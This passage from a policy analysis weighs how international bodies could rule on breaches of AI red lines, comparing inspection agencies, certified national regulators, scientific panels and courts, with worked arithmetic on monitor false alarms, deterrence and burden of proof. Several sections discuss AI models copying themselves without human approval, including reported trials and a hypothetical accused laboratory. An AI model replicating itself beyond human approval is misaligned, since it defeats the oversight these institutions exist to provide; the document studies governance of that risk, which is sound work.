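But the rule binds only OpenAI, which can change it or make the monitor less sensitive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A company that halts automatically may fall behind a rival with no such rule.

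Monitoring for rare violations also produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 research jobs involve a real violation, and a monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless jobs. It will raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. Stopping after every alarm makes sense only if a real violation would do at least ten times as much damage as a needless stop. That condition is easily met when stopping means pausing one training job for an hour, but much less likely to be met when it means withdrawing a product that hospitals and businesses rely on.

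False alarms can also weaken deterrence, because developers gain less from obeying a rule if they may be punished anyway. In the earlier example, a guilty developer had a 36% chance of a penalty of 40. If an innocent developer has a 15% chance of the same penalty, obeying the rule lowers the expected penalty by only (0.36 − 0.15) × 40 = 8.4. This is less than the gain of 10 from a breach, so deterrence fails again.

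Judging each case separately lets people correct such errors and allow for honest mistakes, but it also lets them make exceptions for allies or hesitate, as the IAEA's Board did over Iran. A response fixed in advance leaves less room for all of this. A sensible compromise is to make a short, reversible halt automatic and impose lasting penalties only after a hearing, much as anti-doping organisations suspend some athletes before a tribunal decides their cases.

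Between states, a fully automatic response would be more dangerous. A hacker might fake a violation to trigger sanctions or shut down a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through devices that can also be used for verification. If three governments must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of approving a justified shutdown, the chance of a response is 0.8³, or about 51%. If any one of them can order the shutdown, the chance rises to over 99%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown, letting any one of them order it raises the chance of a mistaken shutdown from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 7.

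## Should a body be created to rule on breaches, and what form could it take?

Governments that wanted someone to rule on breaches of AI red lines could choose among four main designs: an international inspection agency, national regulators certified by an international organisation, a scientific panel that publishes findings, and a court or group of arbitrators. They differ in who appoints the decision-makers, what they can see, how they vote and what happens after a ruling.

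Without a body to rule on breaches, a company answers to each government separately. When people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, major jurisdictions responded within days, but each on its own timetable and under its own law, as Just Security describes. xAI then stopped Grok from making the images, but only in places where they were illegal.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Before those tools were used, someone would have to decide whether a slowdown was necessary.

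### An inspection agency

An agency modelled on the IAEA would employ its own inspectors, and a board of governments would rule on what they found. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements for lessons about AI and lists inspecting facilities first among the IAEA's core powers.

The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also relies on outside checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust between them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty would monitor or ban training runs above set thresholds. A board could much more easily rule on whether a company had exceeded a computing limit than on whether its model could copy itself.

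Member governments would choose the board. The IAEA reserves some seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an AI organisation could do the same for the leading AI countries. American and Chinese officials would then always help to judge American and Chinese companies, unless the rules required them to step aside.

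The voting rule would determine who had a veto. Suppose the United States had 45% of the votes, China 30% and everyone else 25%. Under a simple majority, all the other members voting together could rule against either country. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could block a finding alone but China could not, so China would have little reason to join. A three-quarters rule would give both a veto. Consensus would give every member a veto, though Trager and colleagues note that in practice it tends to favour powerful states.

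Trager and colleagues object to the IAEA model because AI inspectors would have to check the leading powers themselves, and because referring violations to the UN Security Council is slow and highly political. Inspectors might also learn secrets about how companies build their models.

An existing agency could take on part of the work. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points to the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has 193 member states and published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026. Its inspectors would be well placed to judge whether a model gave someone real help with a nerve agent, but they would have no particular expertise in self-replication or cyberattacks.

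### Certified national regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies, leaving inspection to each country's own regulator. To keep its certificate, a country would have to put the international standards into its laws and show that it could enforce them. The market-access scheme that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing the following March is very similar.

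Aviation and finance already have similar systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise aviation safety. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, judges whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes and puts weak performers on public "grey" and "black" lists.

Under the IAIO scheme, members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that ignored them would risk its own certificate. International sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost. Under this scheme, enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But the departure of one large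 market could start a chain of withdrawals.

The IAIO would inspect companies itself only if their government asked it to, perhaps because the country could not afford a capable regulator. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared outside inspection to a safety notice in a lift. If the notice said that the building's owner had done the inspection, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". The same criticism applies to certification, because an American regulator would be inspecting American companies on behalf of everyone else.

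The IAIO's board would include technical experts, civil society and governments of countries with and without frontier AI companies. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the UN, a private non-profit or a public-private partnership. It would cover only civilian AI, so it would have no authority over a model built for an army or an intelligence service. The international-law site Völkerrechtsblog compares four possible forms for an AI organisation and favours an intergovernmental one with a role for experts and civil society.

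*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and suggests giving national bodies a joint international role. Developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and, unlike the present network, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

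### A scientific panel

A scientific panel would probably be the easiest body for governments to accept, because it would establish what had happened and leave the response to them. Several institutions could nominate its members for fixed terms, so that no government controlled a majority. The members could work by consensus and publish any dissents.

The UN's existing panel would need a new mandate to take up complaints about particular incidents. It would also need access to evidence, which only national laws could compel companies to provide. Without those laws, the panel would see only what companies chose to show it, much like the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

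Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* calls for an independent public-interest layer between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. A panel could provide this layer, but if its mandate covered only the facts, it could report that a model had copied itself in 9 of 20 trials and leave each government to decide whether that was a breach.

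### A court or arbitrators

A court would decide both the facts and their legal meaning, and its judgment would bind the parties. In arbitration between states, each side usually appoints one or two arbitrators, and those arbitrators or a neutral official choose the rest. The panel decides by majority. A treaty could let the panel send its own experts into a data centre and treat a refusal to admit them as evidence against the party that refused.

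Judges would have some existing law to draw on. Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies, and gives the example of the International Court of Justice applying the law of armed conflict to all kinds of weapons. But no general rule forbids building a model that can replicate itself, so governments would still have to write that red line into a treaty.

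*Article IX*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, raises the idea of treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to develop superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The annotated treaty draft on the same site is presented as an illustration by people who say they are not experts in international law. A criminal court would try individuals, which might deter a researcher who didn't mind exposing an employer to a fine. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, and a crime that required deliberate intent would not cover accidents.

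Governments can also disable a court by refusing to appoint judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

The table sets out a plausible version of each design.

| Design | Who appoints the judges | What they could see | How they would decide | What would follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
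| Inspection agency | Member governments choose a board | Data centres, records and models, through the agency's own inspectors | Majority or weighted vote | Order to correct the breach; loss of membership rights; referral to the Security Council |
| Certified regulators | Each government appoints its regulator; a mixed board runs the certifying body | Regulators see the models; the certifying body sees laws and regulators' records | Regulators rule on companies; the board votes on countries | National penalties for companies; trade restrictions for countries |
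| Scientific panel | Governments and scientific bodies nominate experts | Whatever companies volunteer or national laws compel | Consensus, with published dissents | Whatever each government chooses |
| Court or arbitrators | Governments elect judges, or each party chooses arbitrators | Evidence from the parties and from court-appointed experts | Majority vote | Binding order; authorised countermeasures if the loser ignores it |

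### What the 2026 legal proposals add

Late in 2026 Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published several arguments for stronger governance of frontier AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. Those warnings could also matter in a particular case, because a company that has publicly said its models may be catastrophic would find it hard to persuade a judge that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

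In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether either country would keep to a deal on restraint depends on how much it could gain by racing while the other held back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race. A country that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 8. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is better when

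10*p* > 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 0.6. Neither country wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so a body that did no more than reveal breaches could be enough to keep them both to the deal.

If racing alone pays 12 instead of 8, racing is always better, however much the countries trust each other. Information alone can't fix this. An expected penalty of 4 for racing alone would bring the payoff back down to 8 and make restraint rational again above the same 60% level of trust. The argument for a body with real penalties is therefore strongest if governments believe that winning the race would be worth more than a shared halt. In both versions a country that holds back alone does worst, which fits the explanation of why a unilateral slowdown fails in josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*

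Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, write that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. This supports the view that a workable agreement is possible, though audits alone would not produce a ruling.

In *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, Karoum (2026) offers a seven-step plan for frontier AI and warns that the technology is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. If speed is the main problem, a permanent body that can issue temporary orders has an advantage over arbitrators the parties must choose after each incident.

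### Who has to prove what

Putting the burden of proof on developers would change a judge's task more than any choice between these designs. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* reported that 25 AI researchers recommended this in *Science* in May 2024. Developers would have to make a safety case like the one the IDAIS scientists called for in Venice four months later.

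Suppose a judge concludes from the evidence that there is a 20% chance that a model can copy itself without approval. The developer wins easily if the accuser has to prove a breach, but loses on the same evidence if it has to show that the model is safe.

The right standard depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *a* be the harm from stopping a model that is safe and *b* the harm from allowing one that is dangerous. A judge who wants to minimise expected harm should stop the model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

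*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If wrongly allowing a model is as harmful as wrongly blocking it, the judge should find a breach when the probability of one exceeds 50%. If wrongly allowing it would be 19 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers when a breach could be irreversible. The judge would still decide only how much doubt about a breach to tolerate, without considering whether the model's benefits justified one.

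The judge's work would also become easier in some ways. The judge would look for gaps in the developer's argument, such as a test on the wrong version of a model or a weak attempt to draw out a hidden ability, instead of having to prove that the ability existed. Inspectors wouldn't have to force their way into a laboratory, because a developer that withheld evidence would not get approval.

Tests that find no sign of an ability can't prove that a model lacks it, so a very strict judge might approve nothing, and a lenient one might approve any safety case that looked thorough. Large companies could also afford more persuasive safety cases than small ones. If the developer also had the burden of proof after an accusation, a government could keep a rival's best company busy defending itself by making repeated unsupported claims.

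A sensible compromise would assign the burden of proof according to timing. Before training or release, the developer would have to make the case for safety. After an incident, the accuser would first have to show credible grounds for suspicion, and the developer would then have to explain the evidence. Lasting penalties would still require proof of a breach.

### Do lines need a judge?

Some of the strongest international norms have worked without a body to rule on breaches. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have lost wars since then and no tribunal existed to punish them for using one. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, but many scholars also credit a taboo that would have made any country that broke it an outcast.

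Harold Koh, who co-wrote the Just Security article, thinks governments tend to accept legal norms that are firmly declared, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. He belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers that has published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations against targets such as health care and elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI.

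On this view, creating a body to rule on breaches could do harm. Governments may sign a broad declaration because nobody will hold them to one precise reading, and a tribunal could deter them from signing. An acquittal on a technicality might also make conduct that most people had condemned seem respectable.

A norm can discourage breaches only if people can tell when one has happened. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, a model's abilities may be known only to its developer. When researchers announced in 2024 that two models had crossed the red line on replication, experts disagreed about whether it mattered, and neither developer faced noticeable political consequences. Grok's images were visible to everyone, and governments reacted quickly without a tribunal, but xAI still did no more than each country's law required. Declared norms are therefore more promising for visible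 uses of AI than for abilities hidden inside a laboratory.

### Could the lines be wrong, or soon out of date?

The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* argues that the analytical foundations for AI governance don't exist yet and people in the field lack even a shared vocabulary. If so, a tribunal created now might spend years enforcing the wrong rules. Its early rulings would become precedents, and companies that had paid to comply would have a reason to defend those rulings. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation for now and first build governments' capacity through reporting rules, whistleblower protection and secure ways to share information.

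Compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and they expected the figure to need regular adjustment. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. A treaty that had permanently fixed the 2023 figure would now cover many models that nobody considers frontier systems.

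Treaties can let their members add or tighten rules later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine a framework convention, in which governments agree on general duties and institutions and add detailed protocols afterwards. They favour a version that includes some specific obligations from the start. The Montreal Protocol goes further and lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification.

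A standing body could also correct a bad red line faster than hundreds of signatories to a declaration could. But the power to revise red lines is considerable, and it will not reassure people who distrust the body.

### Capture and abuse

An agency that could halt AI training anywhere would be very useful to a government or company that wanted to hold back its rivals. Many of the people qualified to work there would come from the companies they had to judge, or hope to join them later. States might also use it to spy, and Trager and colleagues note that some governments are believed to have learned technological secrets through the IAEA.

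*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns that a central institution could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a poor one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Strict rules may also keep countries from joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* separates a developer's decision to take part from its decision to obey the rules. Larger fines deter cheating but can discourage participation. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging participation, and fewer mistaken penalties encourage developers both to take part and to obey.

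Designers could reduce much of the risk of abuse by limiting the body's powers. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends focusing on specific cooperation problems, which would give an agency less power to abuse. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for vetting models in the United States, would make decisions to block or release a model time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. An international body could adopt the same rule, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Trager and colleagues suggest limited terms and regional quotas for staff.

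Governments and companies can already stop a model, so refusing to create a body to rule on breaches would not remove that power. The US Commerce Department, for example, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a hearing or a published standard. A body that held hearings and applied published standards would be harder to abuse than this existing power, though an international one could do more damage if someone captured it.

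### Would a rival let the inspectors in?

Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, their disagreement came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and continued testing underground for decades.

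Inspecting a frontier model would be more sensitive than inspecting a test site, because an inspector could steal the model. A government that regards AI leadership as vital to its security might reasonably refuse that risk, even if it had signed an agreement to allow inspections.

Rival states have accepted inspections before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and inspected each other's sites to verify compliance. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA inspects civil nuclear facilities in China alongside Chinese regulators. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals, because it carries less risk of spreading dangerous capabilities.

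The missile treaty, however, came 24 years after governments failed to agree on inspections in 1963. Governments that want an agreement sooner may have to start with the activities they can check from outside, as in 1963. For AI, that would mean covering large training runs but not replication.

### A laboratory accused of building a model that copies itself

Suppose the United States and China have both accepted a treaty that forbids training a model able to copy itself without explicit human approval. Chinese intelligence then learns that an American company may have trained one. The company has not released the model and denies that the model can do this.

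If China brought a case about an American model to an inspection agency, it would have to decide how much of its intelligence to reveal. It could brief the agency's director privately, as states sometimes do at the IAEA, but the other board members would have to trust a summary. Any inspectors the director sent would need to test the actual model, not a weaker substitute. The American government would probably object to giving a foreign team access, and that is the most likely point for the case to stall. If the rules treated refusal as a violation, the board could act on the refusal without ruling on the model.

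Suppose the inspectors did get in and the model copied itself in 2 of 20 trials. The company could argue, as a sceptic could about the Fudan experiments, that the testers had given the model approval and help. Under a simple majority and the voting weights given earlier, China, with 30%, would need more than 20 of the remaining 25 percentage points held by other countries to win the vote. A finding against the company would then go to the Security Council, where the United States could stall the case again by vetoing any sanctions, although the finding would remain public.

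Under certification, the complaint would go to an American regulator, though it might not be obvious which one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that China has no evaluator with clear authority either. Once the United States had named a regulator, the regulator could test the model within days without exposing any secrets to China. It might conclude that the model could copy itself only with human help, and clear the company.

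China would have little reason to believe this. The certifying body could review the regulator's records and powers, but it would have no right to test the model, and one disputed decision would hardly prove that the whole American system had failed, so certification would stall at this point. Even if the board agreed with China, its main penalty would be to withdraw the American certificate. Every member would then have to restrict trade in products that contained American AI, and most would look hard for a reason not to.

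The same problems would arise if the United States accused a Chinese company, and China could use its veto at the Security Council. Combining the two designs might work better. The home country's regulator could run the test in its own secure facility, while inspectors from countries acceptable to both sides confirmed that it was testing the right model and saw only the result. The two governments would still have to agree beforehand on how many successful copies, made with what tools and instructions, would count as a breach.
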